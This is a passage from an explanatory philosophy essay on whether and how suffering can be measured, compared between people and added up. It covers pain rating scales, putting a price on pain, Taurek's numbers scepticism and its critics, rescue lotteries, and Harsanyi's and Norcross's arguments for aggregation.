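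Sen allowed a range of exchange rates between people and ranked one option above another only if it was better at every rate in the range. In the engineer's choice between keeping the gates closed and opening the east gate, suppose a lost leg still counts as 10, but the easterner's death could count as anything from 50 to 250. The northerners' total is still 300, so an engineer who adds up harms opens the east gate whatever the exact figure. If the death could count as anything up to 500, Sen's method ranks neither option above the other.

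Pivato sets out a model in which only some people's situations can be ranked against each other. If Zara and everyone she loves are healthy and safe, while Juan and everyone he loves are in a concentration camp, Zara is clearly better off. If their circumstances are similar, it may be impossible to say which of them is happier. He argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or redistribute money from the very rich to people in extreme poverty.

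Pivato also points out that people compare different minds whenever they compare stages of their own lives. A woman who says she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing herself with a younger self whose tastes and personality were quite different. Someone deciding whether to have therapy for depression has to compare possible future selves with different desires. If these comparisons make sense, it is hard to see why comparisons between strangers must be meaningless. We have less reason to trust comparisons between strangers, though, because nobody remembers being somebody else the way the woman remembers being a teenager.

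### Is there a quantity to add?

Knutsson (2016) doubts that suffering comes in amounts that can be added up. Weights can be added because two kilograms are twice as much as one, and a pair of objects has a combined weight. He does not believe that suffering has this structure, so he thinks there is no fact about whether Ann suffers five times as much as Ben is happy. He thinks people who make such claims are partly expressing how bad they judge the suffering to be.

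One reply, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, is to measure suffering in the smallest changes a person can notice. By this measure, Adam is suffering twice as much as Bob if he can distinguish twice as many steps between comfort and his present pain as Bob can between comfort and his own. Knutsson objects that Adam might simply be better at telling sensations apart. He also doubts that a brain scanner could settle the matter, because someone would first have to decide what brain activity in Adam amounts to twice as much suffering as a given activity in Bob.

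Knutsson mainly asks whether happiness outweighs suffering across a population. That requires a common zero point, so that lives above it can offset lives below it. The engineer only compares losses, so she does not need one. But Knutsson's deeper doubt, about whether suffering comes in amounts at all, still applies to her. If it does not, neither do losses of well-being through suffering, and her total of 300 would reflect her own judgement about how much each injury matters. She could defend that judgement with reasons, but it would not be a measurement.

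### Ratings, years and weights

Hospitals and health services have to measure suffering somehow. Doctors usually ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Some researchers have patients mark a point on a plain line, or on a line with labels such as "weak" and "strong". If one patient says 6 and another says 3, the doctor can conclude that the first is in more pain only if both use the numbers in the same way. But one patient may use 10 for the worst pain she can imagine, and another for the worst she has had. To conclude that the patient who said 6 is in twice as much pain, the doctor must also assume that every step on the scale is the same size.

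The time trade-off method measures suffering in years of life instead of ratings. Suppose someone expects to live another ten years with back pain and would accept eight years without it instead. She would give up a fifth of her remaining life to be free of the pain, so researchers score its severity as 0.2. To compare her answer with someone else's, they have to assume that a healthy year is worth the same to both. A patient who is desperate to live as long as possible might give up very little time, even if her pain is severe.

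The answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Short agony or long ache* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, 2024) describes a study that used this kind of method with chronic pain patients. When patients answered on paper, the estimated harm was 0.04 for mild pain and 0.26 for severe pain. In face-to-face interviews, the figures were 0.16 and 0.27. Severe pain was therefore rated more than six times as bad as mild pain on paper, but less than twice as bad in the interviews.

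Health services use similar figures on a larger scale. A disability weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death, and multiplying it by the years people spend with a condition gives one measure of the burden of disease. Researchers derive the weights from time trade-offs or by asking people to choose between pairs of imagined conditions. Many of those people have never had the conditions they are judging. The weights also cover mobility, self-care and anxiety as well as pain, so a high weight does not necessarily mean that a condition is very painful. Giving each condition a single weight makes it possible to compare populations, but it treats everyone with that condition as equally badly affected.

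### Putting a price on pain

In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (*Social Science & Medicine*, 2025), Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues measure pain by how much money people would accept to go through it again. They ran three experiments in Zurich with 330 healthy adults, randomly assigned to a more or a less painful condition. In the first, participants received a stronger or weaker electric shock to the forearm. In the second, they felt five seconds of heat at 50°C or 48°C. In the third, everyone felt the 50°C heat, half after a pain-relieving cream was applied to their skin and half after a placebo.

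Participants rated the pain on three standard scales and then made a series of choices between a fixed sum without pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. If someone chose 10 francs without pain over 17.50 francs with it, but accepted 20 francs with pain, the researchers priced her pain at 10 francs. At the end, a computer picked one of her choices at random and the researchers carried it out, so she had a reason to answer honestly.

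The next table gives the average prices when participants saw all the choices in one list. An effect size is a standardised measure of the difference between two groups, and a negative one means the difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

| Experiment | Average price, more painful condition | Average price, less painful condition | Effect size for the price | Effect sizes for the three ratings |
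|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock, 109 people | 16.43 francs | 5.59 francs | 1.72 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Heat, 115 people | 18.11 francs | 4.53 francs | 1.71 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Heat after a cream, 106 people | 20.66 francs | 5.19 francs | 1.84 | −0.52 to −0.36 |

The prices people asked to feel the pain again separated the groups far better than their pain ratings did. In the third experiment, people given a pain-relieving cream rated their pain higher than people given a placebo, yet they asked for much less money to repeat it. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that participants expected a real painkiller to remove the pain completely. When they still felt pain, nearly all of those given the real cream concluded that they had the placebo, which may have raised their ratings.

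Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt* presents the price as a more comparable measure of pain than the familiar 1–10 scale. The experiments support this for groups. Random assignment tends to spread people who care a lot about money evenly across both conditions, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the averages. But the nurse has to compare Maya with Tom, and the experiments did not test whether the person who asks for more money is in more pain. In New Atlas' *Pain gets a price tag*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, one of the economists who ran the study, accepts that people will still price the same pain differently.

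The price people put on their pain can depend on their wealth. If Tom is rich and asks 200 francs to repeat a burn, while Maya is poor and would repeat it for 20, a nurse who went by price would treat Tom first even if the burn hurt them equally. To correct for this, she would have to know how much a franc matters to each of them, which is the kind of comparison between people that the price was supposed to provide. Garagnani and colleagues controlled for income and found that it did not affect their results, but most of their participants were students and many reported little or no income. Among Americans aged 50 and over, *Valuing Pain using the Subjective Well-being Method* puts the value of avoiding pain at $56 to $145 a day and suggests that it varies with income. Prices are therefore a poor way to decide whom to treat first, though they are promising for testing painkillers, where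 researchers can randomise.

### How much worse is severe pain?

Even for one person, it is hard to say how much worse severe pain is than mild pain. In one study that Schuck-Paim and colleagues review, women who were in labour or had recently given birth preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. If the badness of pain is proportional to how long it lasts, pain at 10 was more than twice as bad as pain at 5, and pain at 9 was more than nine times as bad as pain at 1.

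Schuck-Paim and colleagues also discuss a 1980 study by Wallenstein and colleagues, who tried to put pain on a ratio scale, where it makes sense to call one pain three times as bad as another. Patients rated their pain using verbal categories, which the researchers numbered up to 8 for "excruciating". The best-fitting curve was y = 0.99x^2.99 for patients recovering from surgery and y = 1.1x^2.14 for patients with cancer pain, where x is the category number and y is how bad the pain felt. Doubling the category number therefore made pain about eight times as bad after surgery and more than four times as bad with cancer. At category 8, the formulas give 496 and 94, compared with about 1 at the bottom of the scale.

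A commenter on *Short agony or long ache* objected that the category numbers were arbitrary. "Weak" was 3 and "mild" was 4, while "severe" was 7 and "excruciating" was 8, but nothing shows that the two steps are the same size. If patients were responding to the words, the researchers could have changed the exponent by numbering the same words differently. They could even have used the values of y as the category numbers, which would have made the curve a straight line with an exponent of 1. So we can't conclude from the exponents alone that suffering rises faster than the intensity of pain. The ratios between the values of y would still hold after renumbering, provided that patients can judge ratios reliably.

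In reply, Schuck-Paim and colleagues agreed that such scales only rank pains, since nobody knows how patients understand the steps. They explained that they had used "intensity" to mean unpleasantness and were looking for a way to convert the ranking into ratios.

The ratio also depends on which pain we use as the baseline. Another comment pointed out that category 1 in the original study was "none" rather than a mild pain. If we start from "weak" instead, excruciating pain is about 8 times as bad under the cancer formula ((8/3)^2.14) and about 19 times as bad under the surgery formula. The comment also corrected the multiplier in the cancer formula from 1.1 to 1.19, but the multiplier cancels out of the ratios.

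Laboratory experiments have produced much larger figures. When researchers applied heat between 43°C and 51°C, people judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest. These ratios may be so large because the mildest heat hardly hurt, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result. In Garagnani and colleagues' heat experiment, participants began to feel pain at about 45°C on average.

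### Why some researchers do not use a single total

Schuck-Paim and colleagues belong to the Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how much pain farm animals endure. They sort pain into four categories (annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating) and report the time spent in each separately. An animal would not normally tolerate excruciating pain even for a few seconds.

Researchers who record how long an animal spends in each category of pain could multiply each duration by a weight and add up the results, but the weights would be largely guesswork. In one of their examples, an animal spends ten minutes in each category. If excruciating pain is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain, the ten minutes of excruciating pain make up between 90% and more than 99% of the total. A small error in estimating the excruciating pain could therefore affect the total more than everything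 the researchers know about the milder pain. A single total would also hide whether the suffering was brief and extreme or long and moderate, and whether it fell on a few animals or many.

The researchers work out which weights would change a decision, rather than choosing one. An average broiler chicken suffers about 70 seconds of excruciating pain at slaughter when electrical stunning is set to limit damage to the carcass. Lameness causes an average fast-growing broiler about 193,000 seconds of disabling pain and 805,000 seconds of hurtful pain. Excruciating pain would have to be roughly 3,000 times as bad as disabling pain for better stunning to do more good than preventing that disabling pain. If hurtful pain counts as much as disabling pain, the figure rises to about 14,000. Someone who finds both figures implausible can give priority to lameness without settling on an exact weight.

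Even these calculations assume that the badness of pain is proportional to how long it lasts. Schuck-Paim and colleagues doubt that this always holds. Chronic pain can make people more sensitive to later pain and can lead to depression. Memory is also an unreliable guide. When researchers prolong a painful procedure by adding a milder stretch at the end, people remember it as less painful, even though it involved more pain overall.

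### One hour of agony against a thousand hours of mild pain

Suppose a doctor can spare either one person an hour of excruciating pain or 1,000 people an hour of mild pain each. Suppose also that the same words describe the same suffering in everyone, and that an hour of mild pain counts as 1. The hour of excruciating pain could then count as 8, which is close to the lower figure from the 1980 study, or as 10,000, which is within the range from the heat experiments.

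| How many times as bad excruciating pain is | One person's hour of excruciating pain | 1,000 people's hours of mild pain | Whom to spare, if harms add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1,000 | The 1,000 people |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | The one person |

The totals are equal at a ratio of 1,000, so the answer changes there. If the mild pain lasted ten hours, the answer would change at 10,000, assuming again that badness is proportional to time. A doctor following minimax would spare the one person at either ratio, because excruciating pain is the worse harm to any individual. Someone who thinks that unbearable suffering outweighs any amount of mild pain would also spare that person, but would deny that there is a ratio.

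A doctor who adds up harms but cannot choose between the ratios can still use Sen's method. If the true ratio is between 8 and 10,000, she should spare the one person when fewer than 8 others would have mild pain, and spare the others when there are more than 10,000. With 1,000 others, she needs a better estimate of the ratio to decide.

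## Does the number of people harmed matter?

The doctor could not choose between an hour of agony and a thousand hours of mild pain without knowing how much worse agony is. If everyone at risk faces the same harm, she doesn't need to know this, because the options differ only in how many people suffer. Most people think she should then spare as many as she can.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek argues for numbers scepticism, the view that there is no duty to spare the larger group merely because it is larger. He imagines that he owns some of a life-saving drug and that six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek thinks the five's greater number gives him no duty to save them. A numbers sceptic can still accept other reasons for saving the five, such as a promise to give them the drug.

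### What David may do

One of Taurek's arguments begins by supposing that the drug belongs to David. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. David may take his own drug and let the five strangers die.
2. If David may use his drug to save himself, another owner may use hers to save David.
3. So another owner has no duty to save the five.

Few people would dispute that David may keep his drug rather than give it to the five. He values his own life more than theirs, and since none of them has a claim on the drug, he wrongs nobody by taking it. Taurek sees no reason why another owner who cares more about David than about the five should be less free to give David the drug than David is to keep it.

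Many people think they may save a friend instead of five strangers. Taurek also argues that if they are right, they have no duty to save the five, because a personal preference cannot override a real duty. For example, an army doctor who owes her last doses to five soldiers may not give them to a foreign civilian just because she likes him.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David's permission is agent-relative, meaning that he may give priority to himself. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger may save his own arm instead of the first stranger's life, and we could do the same if our own arm were at risk. It doesn't follow that we may save the second stranger's arm and let the first die, because we would lose nothing by saving the life. Similarly, David's permission to save himself doesn't give everyone else permission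 to save him.

Parfit treats friendship similarly. If David is only an acquaintance we like, we should save the five. If we love him, his death would be a terrible loss to us. That loss could excuse us from a general duty to rescue strangers, even if it would not excuse us from a contractual or military one.

Taurek could answer this reply by denying that permissions are ever agent-relative. But he also seems to think that someone may relieve his own minor pain rather than a stranger's agony. Together, these views imply that we have no duty to relieve one stranger's agony rather than another stranger's minor pain. Parfit could think of nobody else who held both views, and he found no defence of the combination in Taurek's article.

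The example is also persuasive partly because David owns the drug. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, imagines instead that six sick people in the wilderness find the medicine in a first-aid kit that belongs to none of them. David might now think it selfish to insist that his life count for as much as the other five combined. Lawlor adds that even if we may save David, saving the five could still be better. So a permission to save David would support numbers scepticism, which is about duty, but would not show that numbers are morally irrelevant.

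### Does anyone suffer the sum?

Taurek has a more direct argument that the five deaths are no worse than David's. If someone told David that it would be worse for five people to die than for him to die, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but David's own death would be worse for David. Nobody would lose more than one life. Parfit reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

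1. Unless we have a special obligation, we have a moral reason to prevent an outcome only if the alternative would be better.
2. The deaths of the five would not be a worse outcome than David's death.
3. So we have no moral reason to save the five rather than David.

Taurek makes the same point about pain. If everyone in a crowd has a minor headache, the headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. He thinks it would be outrageous for the crowd to ask one person to bear something much worse because the total of their own pains is so large.

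Parfit says that people who add up suffering claim only that many headaches can together be as bad as a migraine. He agrees that the headaches are not themselves a migraine. A person might reasonably decide that fifty headaches over her lifetime would be worse than a single migraine, because she would suffer more in total. If fifty different people each had one of those headaches, and each was about as bad, the total suffering would be about the same. Parfit concludes that if we understand a sum of suffering within one life, we also understand it across several.

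The writer C. S. Lewis had argued, like Taurek, that two people with equally bad toothaches do not suffer twice as much as one, because nobody feels the double pain. Parfit asks why the sum should not also have to be felt at a single moment. If it did, a year of pain would contain no more suffering than its worst instant. Parfit suspects that Lewis confused the claim that more people in pain means more pain with the claim that it matters more.

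Taurek's answer to Parfit did not appear until 2021. In it, he said he suspected "a metaphysical fiction" and called pain and suffering "magnitudes that cannot be added or summed across individuals". He therefore denied that a total of different people's suffering exists, not just that it matters.

A numbers sceptic who accepts that pains add up across times but not across people must explain the difference. She could say that someone who has a headache on Monday and another on Tuesday is worse off for having had both, whereas a stranger's headache makes her no worse off. But this shows only that no one person suffers the total across people. It is easier to defend the view that the total exists but has no moral weight of its own. Scanlon's contractualism takes this view, since it lets each person object only on her own behalf. The dispute with Parfit is then about what matters morally, and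 we cannot settle it by pointing out that nobody feels the total.

### Saving more of the same people

Most numbers sceptics do not think it is acceptable to waste the drug. Suppose Aaron and Alex each need half of it. Saving both is better than saving Aaron and throwing away the other half, because it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. This reasoning relies on the Pareto principle, which Taurek reportedly accepted in conversation.

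Muñoz (2022) shows in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that the principle leads to an awkward ranking when numbers do not settle trade-offs. Suppose Betty needs the whole drug.

| Options compared | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save Aaron and Alex, or Aaron alone | Saving both is better | It is better for Alex and worse for nobody |
| Save Aaron alone, or Betty | Neither is better | Each option saves one person, at the other's expense |
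| Save Betty, or Aaron and Alex | Neither is better | The larger number does not settle it |

If "neither is better" means that the options are equally good, saving Aaron alone is as good as saving Betty, which is as good as saving Aaron and Alex. Saving Aaron alone should then be as good as saving both him and Alex, but it is worse in the top row. The ranking therefore violates transitivity, the principle that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

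Kamm uses similar reasoning to argue that numbers count. Her first premise is that it is worse if Aaron and Alex both die than if only Aaron dies. Betty's death is as bad as Aaron's, so we can substitute hers for his and conclude that it is worse if Aaron and Alex die than if Betty does. Lawlor thinks Taurek would reject the first premise. On Lawlor's reading, Taurek would agree that we should save Alex as well as Aaron when we can, but only because that is better for Alex, not because two deaths are worse than one from an impartial point of view.

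The philosopher Weyma Lübbe tries to preserve transitivity by treating saving only Aaron as worse than saving Betty, because Alex then dies needlessly. Muñoz tests this with a case in which 100 people each need 1% of the drug and Betty needs all of it. On Lübbe's approach, saving 99 of the 100 and wasting the last 1% is worse than saving Betty, although two people die in the first case and 100 in the second. The approach also fits poorly with the question "Worse for whom?", since a needless death is no worse for the person who dies than an unavoidable one.

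Muñoz's main objection is that the inconsistency returns when all three options are wasteful. Suppose Aaron, Alex and Alice each need a third of the drug, while Betty and Boris each need half. Saving Aaron alone, saving Aaron and Alex, and saving Betty alone would each let someone die needlessly. Waste therefore no longer gives us a reason to rank saving Aaron alone below saving Betty alone.

He does not think this makes numbers scepticism incoherent. We could give each outcome a separate score for each person instead of a single total. With scores for Aaron, Alex and Betty in that order, saving Aaron and Alex gets (1, 1, 0), saving Aaron alone gets (1, 0, 0), and saving Betty gets (0, 0, 1). One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher for at least one person and no lower for anyone else. This rule gives the three verdicts in the table.

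Taurek's view resembles the way people sometimes rank drinks. Someone may think neither coffee nor tea is better, and prefer slightly hotter coffee to the original coffee, without concluding that the hotter coffee is better than the tea. But a large enough improvement would make the coffee better than the tea, whereas on Taurek's view, saving 100 people is never better than saving one other person merely because of the numbers. Muñoz thinks this refusal to make trade-offs is stranger than the failure of transitivity. He suggests that a more moderate sceptic could let numbers count when the difference is large enough.

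### Breaking a tie

Kamm and Scanlon defend a duty to save the larger group without treating its members' losses as one large loss. Suppose again that we must choose between saving Betty and saving both Aaron and Alex. Betty's claim balances Aaron's, and Alex's claim breaks the tie, so we should save the pair. If we would have tossed a coin whether or not Alex was there, she could complain that her life made no difference to our decision.

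In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning (2023) agrees with Michael Otsuka that this argument does not avoid adding claims together. If we compare claims one at a time, Betty's ties with Aaron's and also with Alex's, and nothing breaks either tie. Alex's claim breaks the tie only if we weigh it together with Aaron's. According to Henning, Kamm later accepted that the argument was open to this objection.

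Parfit and Taurek disagree about what it means to treat people equally. Parfit thinks more people count for more because each counts for one, while Taurek thinks a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality does not settle whether numbers count, and compares the two positions to voting rules. Majority rule treats voters equally because the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences. A unanimity rule also treats them equally, because it gives everyone a veto. Taurek's position is like the unanimity rule in that no group, however large, can outvote one person who has as much at stake as each of its members.

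Besides equality, Kamm and Scanlon need one person's preference to be able to break a tie. This is possible under majority rule but not under unanimity rule. Suppose one option would save David and the other would save Elise and 50 more people. Under unanimity rule, neither option wins, even if Elise moves to David's side. Muñoz does not think this treats her unequally, because everyone else's preference has the same limited effect. A two-thirds majority rule also leaves some ties unbroken without favouring any voter.

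Alex's complaint is therefore weaker than it first seems. Her presence affects what a numbers sceptic is permitted to do, because he must not save Aaron alone when he could save both Aaron and Alex. If she thinks her presence should also decide whether he saves Betty or the pair, she needs a reason other than equal treatment.

### Letting the people at risk decide

Henning tries to supply a reason by considering who should make the decision. Suppose one castaway is on one island and two are on another, and a captain can reach only one of the islands. He cannot satisfy everyone's interest in survival, but he can give everyone an equal say. Henning's argument runs as follows:

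1. Rescuers should respect the equal claims of the people affected to have a say.
2. To respect those claims, they should give each person as much influence as impartiality permits.
3. Majority rule does this.
4. If everyone votes to be saved, majority rule sends the boat to the larger group.

He supports majority rule with a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. According to the theorem, majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets a single voter break a tie by changing her vote.

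The captain must respect the votes even when the castaways choose badly, much as a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of surgery. If all three castaways ask him to toss a coin, he should toss one, though he would rather save the two. When he cannot contact them, he should act on his best guess about how they would vote. Henning compares this to the case of a friend whose house is on fire and whose phone cuts out before she can say what to save. If we know she would choose her stamp collection, we should save it even if we think she would be better off with her diary. If the captain knows nothing else about the castaways, he can assume that they want to be saved.

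Henning argues that the captain's duty is to give everyone an equal vote and that saving the larger group is only the usual result, so the argument doesn't just add up votes instead of losses. On this argument, a captain who refuses to listen and saves the larger group anyway wrongs the castaways as much as if he had saved the smaller group. The argument does avoid adding losses, but it leaves out a common reason for objecting. If the captain saved one castaway instead of two, many people would object partly because an extra person died.

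May's theorem also includes the tie-breaking condition that Muñoz says equality does not require. Henning bases this condition on influence instead. He thinks people whose lives are at stake should sometimes be able to settle a decision, and someone with only a veto can only block one. Taurek would say that the boat's owner should decide. Henning answers that when David owns the drug, he has both his property and his life at stake, while an owner in no danger has only her property. If she refused to rescue anyone because she did not feel like it, others could take her boat.

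### Not knowing who is in the smaller group

*Save the Five* presents another argument for saving the larger group without adding anyone's losses together. Six people are numbered one to six. A die roll has already determined which of them is alone on a small island, and the other five are on a bigger one. The rescuer does not know who is alone. On the rescuer's evidence, each person has a five-in-six chance of survival if the ship goes to the bigger island and a one-in-six chance if it goes to the small one.

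Suppose the rescuer has two buttons for each of the six people. One saves that person only if her number came up, and the other saves her only if it did not. Pressing the second button instead of the first raises her chance of survival from one in six to five in six without affecting anyone else, so it seems clear that the rescuer should press it. Pressing the second button for all six people has the same result as sending the ship to the bigger island.

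Taurek did not object if people who jointly owned a rescue resource agreed in advance to save the larger group, since this would maximise each person's chance of benefiting. A numbers sceptic could say that the duty to save the larger group ends once the rescuer knows who is on the small island, because sending the ship elsewhere then gives that person no chance. But it is hard to say what the rescuer would have to learn. It seems odd that she could lose her duty to save five strangers by learning that the person on the small island is second in alphabetical order, or even by seeing his photograph.

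*Save the Five* suggests that detailed knowledge of people's lives might make a difference. If so, numbers scepticism would not apply to most rescues of strangers, which are the cases Taurek had in mind. A sceptic could instead deny that chances based on the rescuer's ignorance matter once the die has landed. But she would then have to explain why the rescuer should press the better button when only one person is in danger.

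### What each procedure gives David

Taurek says he might toss a coin to decide between David and the five, so that everyone has an even chance. Some readers think he considers the toss a duty. Muñoz reads him as saying only that the toss would best express equal concern, and that he could also choose either side without it. If the owner simply chooses, David's chance depends on her preferences.

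Jens Timmermann's individualist lottery gives each of the six people one ticket. The rescuer draws a ticket, saves the winner, and then saves anyone else she can. David would need the whole drug, but if one of the five wins, she can also save the other four. In this case the chances are the same as in a lottery weighted by group size, but the rescuer doesn't have to give the group itself any weight.

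The next table compares the procedures. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths if the rescuer faced the same choice many times.

| Procedure | David's chance of survival | Each of the five's chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 5) = 3 |
| Lottery proportional to group size | 1/6 | 5/6 | (5/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 5) ≈ 1.67 |
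| Timmermann's individualist lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | About 1.67 |

A majority vote would give David an equal say but no chance of survival if everyone voted to save themselves. The individualist lottery gives him some chance but adds about two-thirds of an expected death. A coin toss gives him a much better chance but adds two expected deaths.

The difference grows with the size of the larger group. With one person against 50, a coin toss leads to 25.5 expected deaths and the individualist lottery to about 1.96. When one person is on one side, the lottery's expected deaths stay below two, however many people are on the other. The philosopher Sanders considers a choice between one person and ten billion, in which a coin toss would give everyone an even chance of survival but would also carry an even chance that ten billion people die.

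Parfit accepts that there is some reason to give David a chance. Tossing a coin between two people gives both a chance, and one person is saved either way. But with five people on the other side, he thinks the risk of saving only David is too great. He also doubts that a coin can remove the unfairness of David's bad luck in needing the whole drug, since it only makes more depend on luck.

Lottery voting is another way to give David a chance. Everyone votes and the rescuer follows one ballot drawn at random, so if all six vote for their own rescue, David's chance is again one in six. Henning objects that if chances matter, people should be able to vote for the chances they want. Suppose eight of nine voters want one island to have a 90% chance of rescue and the ninth wants 80%. If she votes for 0%, the island's overall chance is (8 × 90%) ÷ 9 = 80%, so she gets the chance she wanted even though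 everyone else opposed it.

Lawlor thinks both numbers and chances matter, so we don't have to choose between always saving the larger group and always tossing a coin. If a million people are on one side and a million and one on the other, tossing a coin adds only half an expected death compared with saving the larger group, and it gives a million people a chance of survival they would not otherwise have. He thinks a coin toss might be right in that case, but wrong between one person and five million.

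## Should all harms be added up, with extra weight for the worst off?

Taurek would not add up even equal harms. Full aggregation is the opposite extreme, since it adds up all harms, however unequal they are. If h₁ is the harm an option does to the first person, h₂ the harm it does to the second, and so on for n people, the total is:

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

The decision-maker should choose the option with the lowest total. If one option does a great harm G to one person and another does a small harm s to each of n people, the small harms outweigh the great one whenever n is larger than G/s. As long as s is above zero, some number of people is large enough. With the weights from the flood, it takes more than 100,000 headaches to outweigh a death.

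Many people find that hard to accept. The best argument for adding up harms starts from principles about chance that don't involve headaches or deaths.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians long took the adding for granted. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. The best known is a theorem he published in 1955 about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has three premises:

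- How good prospects are for each person fits expected utility theory. That is, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that one prospect is better for her than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
- How good prospects are morally also fits expected utility theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This principle is called ex ante Pareto.

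According to the theorem, the moral utility of an outcome is then a weighted sum of its utilities for the people in it.

We can see why with Maya and Tom, the nurse's two patients. On each patient's scale, let agony be 0 and no pain be 1. Moderate pain is as good for Maya as a 60% chance of no pain and a 40% chance of agony, so its utility for her is 0.6. Mild pain has a utility of 0.8 for Tom. On the moral scale, let 0 be both patients in agony and 1 be both free of pain. We want to find x, the moral utility of Maya being in moderate pain and Tom in mild pain.

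1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads means moderate pain for Maya and mild pain for Tom, and tails means agony for both. In the second, heads means moderate pain for Maya and agony for Tom, and tails means agony for Maya and mild pain for Tom.
2. Maya has an even chance of moderate pain or agony in both tosses, and Tom has an even chance of mild pain or agony. The tosses are equally good for each patient, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good morally.
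3. The first toss has a moral utility of x/2, because agony for both counts as 0.
4. When Tom is in agony whatever happens, the moral ranking has to follow what is good for Maya. If freeing her alone from pain has a moral utility of w, moderate pain for her has 0.6w. Likewise, if freeing Tom alone has a moral utility of v, mild pain for him has 0.8v.
5. The second toss therefore has a moral utility of (0.6w + 0.8v)/2. Since the tosses are equally good, x = 0.6w + 0.8v.

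The weights w and v show how much each patient counts. If they count equally, each weight is 0.5 and x is 0.7.

The proof assumes that any condition of Maya's could occur alongside any condition of Tom's. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless, because ethical theories should also cover cases that are merely possible.

Anyone who rejects adding has to reject one of the premises, and the two coin tosses suggest which. In the first toss, Maya and Tom either both escape agony or both suffer it. In the second, exactly one of them suffers it. Someone who cares about equality may think the first toss is better, even though neither patient has a reason to prefer it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but deny it for risky prospects. Others reject part of expected utility theory.

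### Do the utilities measure well-being?

Maya's 0.6 came from comparing moderate pain with a gamble, so it doesn't follow that moderate pain puts her 60% of the way from agony to comfort. Economists first acclaimed Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking, but Amartya Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces this criticism to the claim that utilities like Maya's only rank prospects, whereas a utilitarian needs numbers that measure how much better one condition is than another.

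The difference affects what we ought to do. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. In one outcome, two people each have a well-being of 5. In another, the first has 10 and the second has 0. Total well-being is 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome is better by Harsanyi's theorem.

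Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem shows that the right attitude to inequality between people matches the right attitude to risk within one life. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, a certain well-being of 5 is better for a person than an even chance of 10 or 0. They agree with Sen that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism. For that, we would have to add that a prospect is better for someone whenever her expected well-being is higher. Staking a moderately good life on an even chance of double or nothing would then be as good for her as keeping it, and few people would advise that bet.

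They suggest an indirect defence. If the theorem's premises are true and it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality seems the natural choice because it is symmetric. But that is a weak reason to tell people that they are wrong to be cautious about their own lives.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being has a precise scale of its own. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to volume or side length. If "twice as well off" is similarly unclear, we may be free to define it by people's preferences between gambles, and adding utilities would then be adding well-being. This won't persuade anyone who already has another measure, such as the number of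 healthy years a patient would give up to avoid a pain.

Harsanyi also argued that a moral judgement should match what a rational, sympathetic observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. According to *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024), Harsanyi proposed converting everyone's utilities into a common unit to do this, which brings back the problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's.

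Sen's objection is about what we should add up. Harsanyi's premises lead to a sum whether utility rises in proportion to well-being or more slowly, and in that sum enough small losses outweigh a large one.

### A death and five million headaches

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, defends that result by a different route. Ordinary moral intuition supposedly ranks one premature death as worse than any number of moderate headaches lasting a day. Norcross argues that most people's other judgements contradict this:

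1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.
3. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have headaches.

Five million such risks lead to five deaths on average, which supports the first judgement. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least two people die is about 96%. To support the second judgement, Norcross imagines five million people who each drive out to buy headache tablets, assuming that the drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Hardly anyone would tell them to stay at home. With the weights from the flood, the death counts as 100, the risks as 500 and the headaches as 5,000, so a decision-maker who adds up harms agrees with all three lines.

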